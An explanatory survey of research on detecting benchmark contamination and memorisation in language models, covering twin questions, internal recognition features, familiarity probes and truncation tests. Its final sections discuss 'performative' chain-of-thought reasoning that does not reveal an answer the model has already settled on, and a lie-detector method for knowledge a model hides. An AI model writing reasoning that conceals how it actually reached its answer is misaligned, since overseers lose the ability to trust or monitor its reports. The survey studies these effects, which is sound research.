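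4. Score the forced answers on the originals and on the twins.
5. Test whether the score on the originals is higher than chance variation would explain.

In one original problem, 6 books make a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 160 pages. In its twin, 5 notebooks make a stack 15 inches thick, at 90 pages to the inch, so the average notebook has 270 pages. Having memorized the first answer doesn't help a model solve the twin.

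The method uses four measures. Accuracy is the share of forced answers that are right. Consistency is the share that match the answer the same model gives after writing out its reasoning, which can be calculated without an answer key. The other two require access to the model's probabilities. First-token probability is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the right answer. Whole-answer probability averages over all K tokens of the right answer, using the geometric mean:

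whole-answer probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

Probabilities can reveal a stored answer that has become more likely without becoming the model's first choice. They also require fewer questions. On a model that Lan and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, first-token probability gave a strong signal with 50 questions, while accuracy needed 200 to 500 and consistency needed about 1,000.

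The last step produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model did no better on the originals. Lan and colleagues convert it into a score they call contamination confidence, C:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p) when p is below 1/e (about 0.37), and B = 1 otherwise

C = B / (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how strongly the data can favour contamination over no contamination. If the two were equally likely beforehand, C is the highest probability of contamination that the result can support. C is 0.71 for a p-value of 0.05 and 0.89 for a p-value of 0.01. The minimum of C is 0.5, which means no evidence.

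The gap is a better guide than C to how much the model recalled. Lan and colleagues present C as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but it depends heavily on the number of questions. For the deliberately contaminated model, a gap of 10 percentage points on 50 questions gave a C of 0.58, while a gap of about 8 points on 500 questions gave 0.999.

### Why written reasoning hides recall

The effect of withholding the reasoning is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a model gets the following shares of questions right:

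| Invented example | Forced answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 45% | 97% |
| Twin questions | 12% | 95% |

The model has no stored answers to the twins, so the 12% estimates how often it can compute the answer silently, including a few lucky guesses. If the originals are equally hard, silent computation should also solve 12% of them. The remaining 33 percentage points of its accuracy on the originals estimate recall.

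More precisely, the 33 points count the questions that the model got right only because of recall. It may also have stored answers to some questions it could have computed anyway. If stored answers are equally common among both kinds of question, their share r satisfies

45% = r + (1 − r) × 12%

which gives r = 37.5%.

If the model can write out its reasoning and solves 95% of the twins, recall can help on the originals only with the 5% it would otherwise miss. Its expected score on the originals is 37.5% + 62.5% × 95%, or about 97%. The same amount of recall that produced a 33-point gap in forced answers now produces a 2-point gap, which could easily arise by chance with 500 questions in each set.

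Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's results follow this pattern. Its developers say they trained it on the GSM8K training set. When it reasoned in writing, it solved 95.8% of the original questions from that set and 96.2% of their twins. When it had to answer without written reasoning, it solved 42.3% of the paraphrased originals, which have the same answers as the training questions, but only 33.2% of the twins.

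This limits what older tests such as GSM1k can show about strong models. Similar accuracy on old and new questions means that the model can solve the new ones, but it may still have stored answers to the old ones. This also suggests a check on correctness probes. If a model solves originals and twins equally often in writing, a probe that scores the originals higher is probably responding to familiarity.

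Forced answers can also miss recall when a model has memorised a whole worked solution and can reach the answer only by reciting it. The model would fail the question if it couldn't write out the solution, and the test would count the question as not recalled. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5's responses to cut-off questions often included coherent derivations, and suggests that the training data contained full solutions.

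### Results on named models

Lan and colleagues first tried the method on questions that the models' developers confirmed they had used in training, then on GSM1k, which is newer than both models tested on it. The table gives the accuracy of forced answers.

| Model | Questions | Originals | Paraphrases | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM8K, training set | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
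| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | MATH, training set | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH, training set | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | MATH, training set | 22.1% | not reported | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM1k (unseen) | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM1k (unseen) | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |

The gaps are clear on questions the models had trained on and close to zero on unseen ones. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math kept about two thirds of its advantage after paraphrasing. Even so, most of its correct forced answers don't depend on recall, because it also got 31.3% of the twins right.

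Lan and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on six paraphrases of each question in half of Omni-MATH, an olympiad math benchmark. On a sample of 1,000 original questions from that half, forced answers were correct 26.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the twins. On the held-out half, C was between 0.55 and 0.64 on all four measures, close to its minimum of 0.5.

They also tested models on the public test questions, where nobody outside the companies knows for certain what the training data contained:

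| Model | GSM8K originals / twins | C | MATH-500 originals / twins | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7% / 28.1% | 0.62 | 34.0% / 32.4% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 | 27.8% / 27.1% | 0.50 | 29.4% / 26.0% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% / 53.0% | 0.86 | 38.0% / 32.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% / 53.7% | 0.55 | 39.6% / 37.6% | 0.55 |

Judged by accuracy, GPT-4o shows the strongest evidence of recall, though its largest gap is only 5 points. The GPT models also got more than half of the GSM8K twins right without writing any reasoning, so a correct forced answer from a strong model is poor evidence of recall unless there is a twin to compare it with.

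On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math's forced answers were only 1.6 points more accurate on the originals than on the twins. This is surprising because, in the completion test, a model from the same series could finish more than half of these questions word for word. Qwen2.5-Math did give the first token of the right answer a higher average probability on the originals (0.36) than on the twins (0.27). It seems that the model had seen the questions and that this made the right answers more likely, but seldom by enough to change what it wrote. Memory of a question's text is therefore a poor measure of how often the model recalls the answer.

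A negative result does not prove that a model is uncontaminated. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that further training can weaken the signals that contamination detectors depend on.

### If the twins are harder

Treating the gap as evidence of recall assumes that the twins are as hard as the originals. People who write mathematics questions tend to choose convenient numbers, and a rewrite can replace them with harder ones. For example, multiplying 23 by 37 takes the same written method as multiplying 20 by 30 and uses numbers of about the same size, but it is much harder to do in one step.

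In the invented example, suppose the model has never seen any of the questions, but can silently compute 45% of the originals because their numbers are easy and only 12% of the twins because theirs are awkward. The forced answers would look the same as before, and with enough questions C would be close to 1, even though the whole gap came from difficulty.

The best check is to run both sets on a model known not to have seen the originals. If this clean model gets 15% of the originals and 14% of the twins right, the twins are about as hard as the originals, and difficulty explains little of the 33-point gap. If it gets 40% and 11% right, most or all of the gap comes from difficulty. A clean model that gets 2% and 1% right is too weak for this comparison, since it fails nearly all the questions in both sets.

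Capable models with known training data are hard to find. Lan and colleagues call the approach highly impractical and rely on three other checks. In one check, five people split up 100 twins from each benchmark, so that one person judged each twin. They found 93 of the GSM8K twins and 94 of the MATH twins to be as hard as the originals. However, people judge how hard a question is to work through, which may differ from how hard it is for a model to answer immediately.

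As another check, the model solved nearly equal shares of the originals and twins when it reasoned in writing. This is weak evidence that the two sets are equally difficult, because a model that solves about 96% of both has little room to show a difference. Lan and colleagues also use this result as evidence that reasoning hides recall, and if it does, we can't learn much about difficulty from the scores.

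The GSM1k comparison is the most convincing of the three because it tests the same model on questions the model can't have seen. Lan and colleagues also wrote twins for the GSM1k questions and found no gap, so their way of writing twins does not seem to make school mathematics questions harder. The held-back half of Omni-MATH provides a similar check for competition problems. There is no such check for MATH, which has the largest gaps.

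Senatorov and colleagues show why a clean model is useful, though with a different test. They put another question from the same benchmark before each item and measured whether this lowered the probability the model gave the item's text, which they take as a sign of memorisation. For Qwen3-4B, the probability fell on 45.9% of MATH items. For Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the release of MATH, it still fell on 14.9%. Since Pythia can't have memorised MATH, about a third of the Qwen3-4B figure might come from something other than memory. On GSM8K, the rates were 28.2% and 1.3%, so the correction is small. A model as small and old as Pythia-1.4B would probably get too few forced answers right to serve as the clean model for twin questions.

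### Questions with no stored answer

Researchers can avoid the need for twins by using questions whose answers have never been published. *Reasoning or Memorization?* does this with randomly generated arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. The researchers wanted to explain why training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were right, raised its accuracy on MATH-500. Much of the gain came from the model getting used to the prompt format. On the new arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved accuracy, but random rewards did not. The researchers conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. This is plausible, but long arithmetic expressions exercise different skills from competition problems, so contamination isn't the only difference between the two sets.

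An open problem rules out a stored answer even more clearly, because nobody has found the answer yet. One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. For decades researchers had made only slight improvements, and many assumed that no method could lower the exponent. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it.

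Claude could still have recalled the methods that went into it. Researchers already knew how to turn 3SUM into a task about sets. Given N sets on each side and a list of pairs, the task is to find which pairs have a member in common. One can write each side's sets as a matrix and multiply the two matrices. Each entry in the product counts the members that one pair shares, and only the entries for the listed pairs matter. If there are D possible members and about N²/√D listed pairs, checking the pairs one at a time takes about N² × √D steps. Computing the whole product takes at least N² steps.

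The new algorithm needs about N²/D^0.063 steps. It adapts a matrix multiplication method that Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an algebraic identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Its new part is skipping every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) likewise credits the identity and most of the conversions to earlier work, and the central idea of exploiting the short list of wanted entries to Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper.

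Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, so part of the discovery was finding an old identity that would work. This resembles the earlier example of a model that has learned the rule n(n+1)/2 and applies it to a new sum, except that here nobody knew which rule to apply.

Open problems are too few and too varied to measure how often a model relies on recall, and solving one is weak evidence of how the same model answers benchmark questions. Each can also be used as a test only once. The 3SUM algorithm is now in print, so a future model that produces it may be reciting it.

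## Looking for recognition inside the model

A model trained on a question may keep a trace of it in its hidden states, even when its output shows no sign of it. Researchers looking for such traces have found internal signals that separate famous names from invented ones, trivia from mathematics, and right answers from wrong ones. Nobody has yet found a signal that shows a model was trained on a particular question, rather than that the question is easy for it to answer.

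### Known and unknown names

Early work looked for recognition of names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

They then analysed the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

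hidden state ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Researchers call each direction d a feature, and the number a says how active it is. Most features are inactive on any given token. To find features for known names, Ferrando and colleagues ranked them by

separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name and appeared in the middle layers. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the top known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the top unknown-name feature.

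Steering showed that these features affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

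The mechanism seems to work partly through attention. Some attention heads in later layers carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too.

These labels record whether the model could state facts about a name, not whether the name was in its training data. A name could appear there many times without the model retaining any of the tested facts. Ferrando and colleagues partly addressed this with the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. On these titles, the unknown-name features were more active and the known-name features less active. But the models can't state facts about those songs either, so the test doesn't separate recognition from ease of recall.

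### How a familiar name can produce an invented answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names help determine whether the model answers a factual question or says that it doesn't know. When this mechanism misfires, the model can hallucinate, meaning it states something false as fact.

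Misfires can happen because recognising a name is different from storing a particular fact about it. Suppose a chemist's name appeared in hundreds of a model's training documents, none of which gave her birthplace. When asked where she was born, the model recognises the name, which suppresses the "I don't know" response, so it writes a plausible place instead. The steered answer about Wilson Brown is an artificial version of the same error.

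Difficulty also affects this mechanism. A 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved", which modulates another feature for unknown answers. Asking the model to role-play as a child also strengthened its "I don't know" response, although it could answer the same question without the role-play. An active "unknown answer" feature is therefore poor evidence that something was missing from the training data.

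The content of the hidden state may be more informative than a single feature. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared the small model Phi-2's hidden states on prompts about famous scientists and on otherwise identical prompts about invented people. It subtracted one hidden state from the other and translated the difference into words from the model's vocabulary. The words for real names were factual associations, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie, while those for invented names were only fragments of the name. Phi-2 gave confident, specific answers in both cases, and the entropy of its predictions could not be used to distinguish recall from invention.

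Newer models also make recognition errors. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gave three of them slightly altered names of public figures and entirely made-up names:

| Model | Took an altered name for the real person | Claimed to know a made-up name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.2% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.9% |

Treating an altered name as a typing error is often sensible, so the last column is better evidence of false recognition.

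Recognition can also override information in the prompt. *Entity recognition as a selective modulator*, a forum post about Llama 3.1, describes prompts that mention Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary. Her name moved isolation and quarantine to the top of the model's list of public health measures, regardless of the laboratory results in the prompt. Something similar may happen when a model gives the original answer to a question whose numbers have changed.

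### One direction for reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made a broader claim. They proposed that a single direction in the hidden states controls whether a model reasons or relies on memory. They calculated it from two sets of questions, using the hidden state at the last token of each:

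r = average hidden state for reasoning questions − average hidden state for memory questions

Typical examples are "What is (5+2)×3?" for reasoning and "What is the capital of the United States?" for memory. The reasoning set included GSM8K and the memory set included PopQA. GPT-4o scored each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark, from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and 0.5 was the cutoff between memory and reasoning questions.

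For Llama3-8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Coding problems, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the two sets.

Hong and colleagues then steered four models by adding a multiple of r to the hidden states for reasoning questions and subtracting a multiple of r for memory questions. They tuned the multiple on separate validation questions. The table shows percent accuracy before and after steering.

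| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Steering usually helped, although the gains on GSM8K and PopQA were mostly small. These are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so steering may have helped partly by making them answer in the expected format. The table compares steered models only with unsteered ones, not with models steered in a random direction.

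Another experiment used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Since every answer was wrong to begin with, no intervention could have lowered accuracy.

The main problem is that the two sets contain different kinds of question. A GSM8K problem gives quantities in a story several sentences long, while a PopQA question names a person or thing and asks for one fact about it. A direction that separates these sets could represent topic, vocabulary or the type of answer expected. Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the sets across subjects, answer formats and languages. That makes it less likely that a single superficial cue explains the separation, but questions that need calculation tend to resemble one another in any language.

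The labels also don't take into account what the model saw in training. A GSM8K problem that a model had memorised word for word would still be labelled a reasoning question. Hong and colleagues come closest to testing exposure when they compare GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems. Suppressing the direction hurt performance more on the new versions than on GSM8K, and mild suppression slightly improved performance on GSM8K. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and could rely on memory instead. But the new versions may also be harder, and any disturbance would probably hurt performance more on harder problems.

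### Testing the direction

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how much a question's wording alone reveals about which set it came from. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 math questions from MATH-500 and GSM8K and 200 trivia questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Nabi matched the two sets for length because, in an earlier comparison of MATH-500 with PopQA, question length alone had separated the sets with an AUROC of 0.994.

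| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question length, after matching | 0.66 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.991 |
| One direction in the hidden states | 1.000 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 0.48 |

Word counts did almost as well as the hidden states. The direction also scored about 0.992 at the first layer, before the model could have done much reasoning or recall. Nabi concludes that the direction separates these groups of questions but may not represent reasoning itself.

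Nabi also tested whether the direction persists after further training. The comparison model was a public version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Nabi calculated the direction separately for each model and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.453 across the layers and was lowest in the middle layers, at 0.17. A newly fitted probe still separated the two groups perfectly.

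The trained model still encodes the difference, but along a substantially different direction, which matters for methods that extract a direction once and reuse it throughout training. The old direction may still be useful, though. Its cosine similarity with the new one is 0.453, while two random directions in this model's 1,024-dimensional hidden states would typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude. The best way to find out is to apply the old direction to the trained model.

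Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate recall and reasoning components instead of a single direction. They compared activity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions, then disabled the components most associated with each type. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning components lowered it by 14% on reasoning questions and 3% on recall questions. Disabling the same number of random components lowered it by 2% on both.

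This pattern is what one would expect if recall and reasoning partly use different mechanisms, but the evidence is weak. With 30 questions of each type, a 15% drop amounts to about five questions at most. Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and later ones reasoning, but this fits poorly with their own list of consistently specialised layers. It assigns layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and fifteen others, from layer 3 to layer 25, to recall. Here too, the types of question differ. One recall question asks for the capital of France, while its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

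### Early answers as a sign of exposure

Researchers build contamination detectors using questions a model has probably seen and questions it probably hasn't. He and colleagues built one from their measurements of early digit preferences. At each layer, they recorded the probability of each digit, the largest of these probabilities and their entropy, along with the change in each since the previous layer. A small neural network then classified the whole sequence as contaminated or clean.

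For Qwen2.5-7B, the detector's AUROC was 0.98 on the original questions, 0.94 after rephrasing and 0.84 after translation into French. It caught 63.1% of the rephrased contaminated questions, compared with 16.7% for a completion test. The detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones.

The contaminated questions came from MATH-500 and older AIME competitions, and the clean ones came from AIME 2025 and two other benchmarks. The detector's input includes the probability of each digit, so it might partly learn which answers are typical of each source.

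He and colleagues ran another experiment that avoids this problem. They trained a model on a fixed set of questions and applied the same detector before and after. The share of questions the detector flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, depending on how much of the model the training could change. In the case with the largest rise, the model could complete 78.5% of the questions word for word after training, up from 17.8%. The questions were the same throughout, so the rise must come from the training.

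The experiment still doesn't separate familiarity from ease, because repeatedly training a model on a question also makes that question easier for it. Early digit preferences could appear for any answer the model produces easily, including the answer to a simple sum that wasn't in its training data. One could test this by training a model on similar questions until it solves the target questions easily, while keeping the targets out of training. If the detector still flagged the targets, it would be responding to ease.

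### Recognising the right answer

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) studied recognition of answers to find knowledge that a model hides. The method is adapted from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true detail.

Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and took the hidden state at the last token of each option. On questions the model could answer, Dingeto calculated the average difference between the hidden states of the correct option and the wrong ones. For a new question, the method picks the option whose hidden state lies furthest in the direction of that difference.

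When prompts told eight models from five families to contradict their own knowledge, this method still identified the correct option in 70–87% of cases. Its accuracy was 28–40% on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After training designed to remove the knowledge, accuracy fell to about that 28–40% range. Steering gave some evidence that the models use the signal. Adding the direction to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

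"Recognition" here means that the model treats an option as correct. A model that worked out the answer from the question would produce the same signal as one that had memorised it. The method is therefore useful for finding hidden knowledge, but it can't show whether the question was in the model's training data.

### A stricter test for familiarity

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, set out to test familiarity without these confounds. The protocol looks for differences between a suspect set of questions, which may have been in the training data, and a reference set, which was not:

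1. Use comparable questions. Someone who reads only the text should be unable to guess which set a question came from. The best way to ensure this is to split one pool of questions at random before training and include only one half in the training data. Newly written counterparts such as GSM1k are a weaker substitute.
2. Save the hidden states from every layer before the model sees or writes any part of the answer.
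3. Measure what the text gives away. A classifier tries to separate the sets using surface features, such as length, letter sequences, the proportion of digits, and how predictable the text is to another model. If it succeeds, the sets aren't comparable and the test gives no verdict.
4. Train a linear probe at each layer to separate the two sets, and measure its accuracy on questions left out of the training.
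5. Calculate how the accuracy changes from layer to layer, and subtract the change that surface differences would produce.
6. Compare the result with what chance produces when the labels are shuffled.

Step 5 replaces a simpler statistic, the probe's accuracy minus the surface classifier's accuracy, which failed in Braun's simulations. The surface classifier's accuracy depends on how many features the researcher gives it. In simulations with no contamination, the simpler statistic gave false positives 3% of the time with a small set of surface features and 99% of the time with a large one.

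A depth contrast avoids this by giving the layers weights w that add up to zero:

contrast = Σ w × (probe accuracy − surface accuracy) = Σ w × probe accuracy

The surface accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels out of the contrast. If two layers are weighted −1 and +1 and have probe accuracies of 52% and 58%, the contrast is 6 points regardless of the surface accuracy.

Surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect from one layer to the next. To measure this, Braun splits half of the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. The model has seen neither group, so familiarity can't explain any change across layers in how well the two can be told apart. Subtracting this placebo contrast reduced false alarms in one set of simulations from 72% to 5%. The placebo needs its own questions, so the reference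 set has to be twice as large as the suspect set.

In step 6, the researcher shuffles the suspect and reference labels many times and refits the probes each time. The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles whose contrast is at least as large as the real one:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or exceed the real contrast) / (1 + number of shuffles)

### Why the probe must not see the answer

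The rule in step 2 matters because a hidden state taken after the answer can reflect how well the answer matches the model's predictions. A probe on that state can distinguish questions the model is good at. If the suspect questions are easier, the probe will separate the sets even when the model has seen none of the questions.

Matching the sets for difficulty doesn't solve this. Suppose a model with no exposure would solve half the questions in each set. After training on the suspect set, it solves 70% of the suspect questions and still 50% of the reference questions. Suppose also that a probe detects only whether the model can answer a question, and labels the question "seen" if it can. The probe will be right on 70% of the suspect questions and 50% of the reference questions. Its average accuracy will be 60%, which is above chance, even though it doesn't detect any record of exposure.

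The probe has only measured the 20-point gap in scores again. Contamination may well have caused the gap, but practice on similar questions could have too. The probe would give the same 60% in either case, so it can't provide independent evidence about the cause. Braun argues that such evidence is the reason to look inside the model at all.

Taking the hidden state before the answer reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because correctness probes can partly predict success from the end of the question. If training on a question makes the model more likely to answer it correctly, a probe for familiarity could still be detecting that improvement instead. Ruling this out would require comparing seen and unseen questions that the model itself solves equally often.

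### What the protocol found

Braun first applied the protocol to two small models from the Pythia family, whose training data is public. In four comparisons between training text and held-out text from the same sources, it found no sign that the models recognized the training text. The protocol gave no verdict on WikiMIA, a dataset researchers often use to test detectors of training text, because its seen and unseen texts come from different periods, and a classifier with no access to the language model could separate them with about 86% accuracy.

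Earlier results on WikiMIA are therefore weak evidence about memory. Braun cites a probe by Liu and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.70 on WikiMIA. The same probe scored only 0.54 and 0.52 on a model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where seen and unseen questions came from the same benchmarks.

The strongest test used contaminated models from the same project. They have 1.4 billion parameters, and their training data included randomly selected questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. Braun tested models trained on these questions 7 or 50 times, using either the full record or only the short question. The last column includes the uncertainty in the placebo baseline.

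| Copies in training | Text read by the probe | p, baseline treated as exact | p, uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |

The result of 0.0075 is weak evidence of a detection, because it came from the model exposed to 7 copies, and 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. With the same 7 copies, reading only the question gave a contrast in the opposite direction. No result was significant before Braun subtracted the placebo.

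The baseline was the cause. It depends on a random split of the reference questions, but the original protocol treated it as exact. Braun recalculated it with eight different splits for each comparison. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results, so the correction was noisier than the chance variation the test allowed for. Including this noise raised the p-value to 0.0745, and no comparison showed contamination.

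It is still unclear whether models have a general familiarity direction. In simulations, the protocol detected differences of roughly one to two accuracy points 80% of the time, but it is less sensitive on real text, where the baseline is noisier. A linear probe would miss a trace that isn't linear, and a depth contrast would largely miss one that appears in the first layers and then stays constant. Larger models may also retain more.

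### Easy questions that look familiar

Exposure makes a question easier, but Braun points out that easy questions are also more likely to recur online, since they tend to be shorter and more formulaic. The sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 appears in many textbooks, while an intricate olympiad problem may appear in only one archive. A familiarity score can therefore be higher on questions the model answers correctly even if exposure didn't help it.

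The detector from He et al. produced a result of this kind. It labelled 94.9% of MMLU's mathematics questions as resembling seen ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those than on the rest. They see this as evidence that the detector tracks familiarity, but they did not control for difficulty.

An invented example shows how large the effect of difficulty can be. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and has memorised none of them. A detector gives high scores to a group that is 80% easy and low scores to a group that is 20% easy:

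| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| High familiarity score | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% |
| Low familiarity score | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% |

The 36-point gap comes entirely from difficulty. If a researcher resamples both groups so that half the problems in each are easy, both accuracies become 60% and the gap disappears. Any gap that remained after this matching would be better evidence that exposure had raised the score.

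To do this with real questions, Braun proposes rating each one by the share of a panel of other models that answer it correctly, then matching the groups on that rating. The model under test may find a question easy because it memorised it, so matching on its own pass rate would remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. Researchers also have to measure the detector's accuracy on questions they didn't use to fit it.

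A panel measures only the difficulty that models share, and its models may have trained on the same public questions. Memorised questions would then appear easy in the panel's results too, and matching would hide some of the contamination. Braun therefore recommends panel models that are older than the benchmark, or whose training data researchers have checked.

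## Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model may already have an answer when it starts writing its reasoning, either from recall or from working it out silently. To find out when the answer is settled, researchers stop the model at successive points in its reasoning and make it answer immediately, or they train a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden states. Models often settle on an answer to easy questions at or near the start. On harder questions, they more often reach the answer as they write.

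### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the truncation test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, they sampled 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and made the model answer at each cut. If the answer stops changing at some point, the reasoning after that point did not affect it.

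The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it changed answers more often than on any task except AQuA, yet accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise, so this model was not simply using the extra tokens for hidden computation.

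A stable answer may just mean that the question is easy. On the easier of the two ARC science sets, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so its two answers had to match on at least 92% of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) criticises a simplified version of the test that checks only whether the answer is the same with and without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

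Forced answers can also miss an answer the model has nearly reached, as often happened in the experiment by Afzal and colleagues. This is one reason to use probes as well.

### Easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which needs more multi-step reasoning.

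At each point in the reasoning, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice:

- A probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to the informative ones.
- A prompt forced the model to answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or said that it was too early to tell.

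On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text reader matched their accuracy only later. Goodfire, where most of the authors work, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the best probe was 88% accurate, averaged over all positions. Probes that used a single token's hidden state reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

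Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model can already give its answer but the text does not yet reveal it. They measured this as the difference in how the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near 0 means the two rose together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

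The contrast between the benchmarks is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. The measure also depends on the text reader's instructions. The reader was told to wait for evidence in the text instead of solving the question itself, so it will start far behind the probe on any question the model can answer immediately. A large value mostly shows that the model had an answer early, not that it was concealing one.

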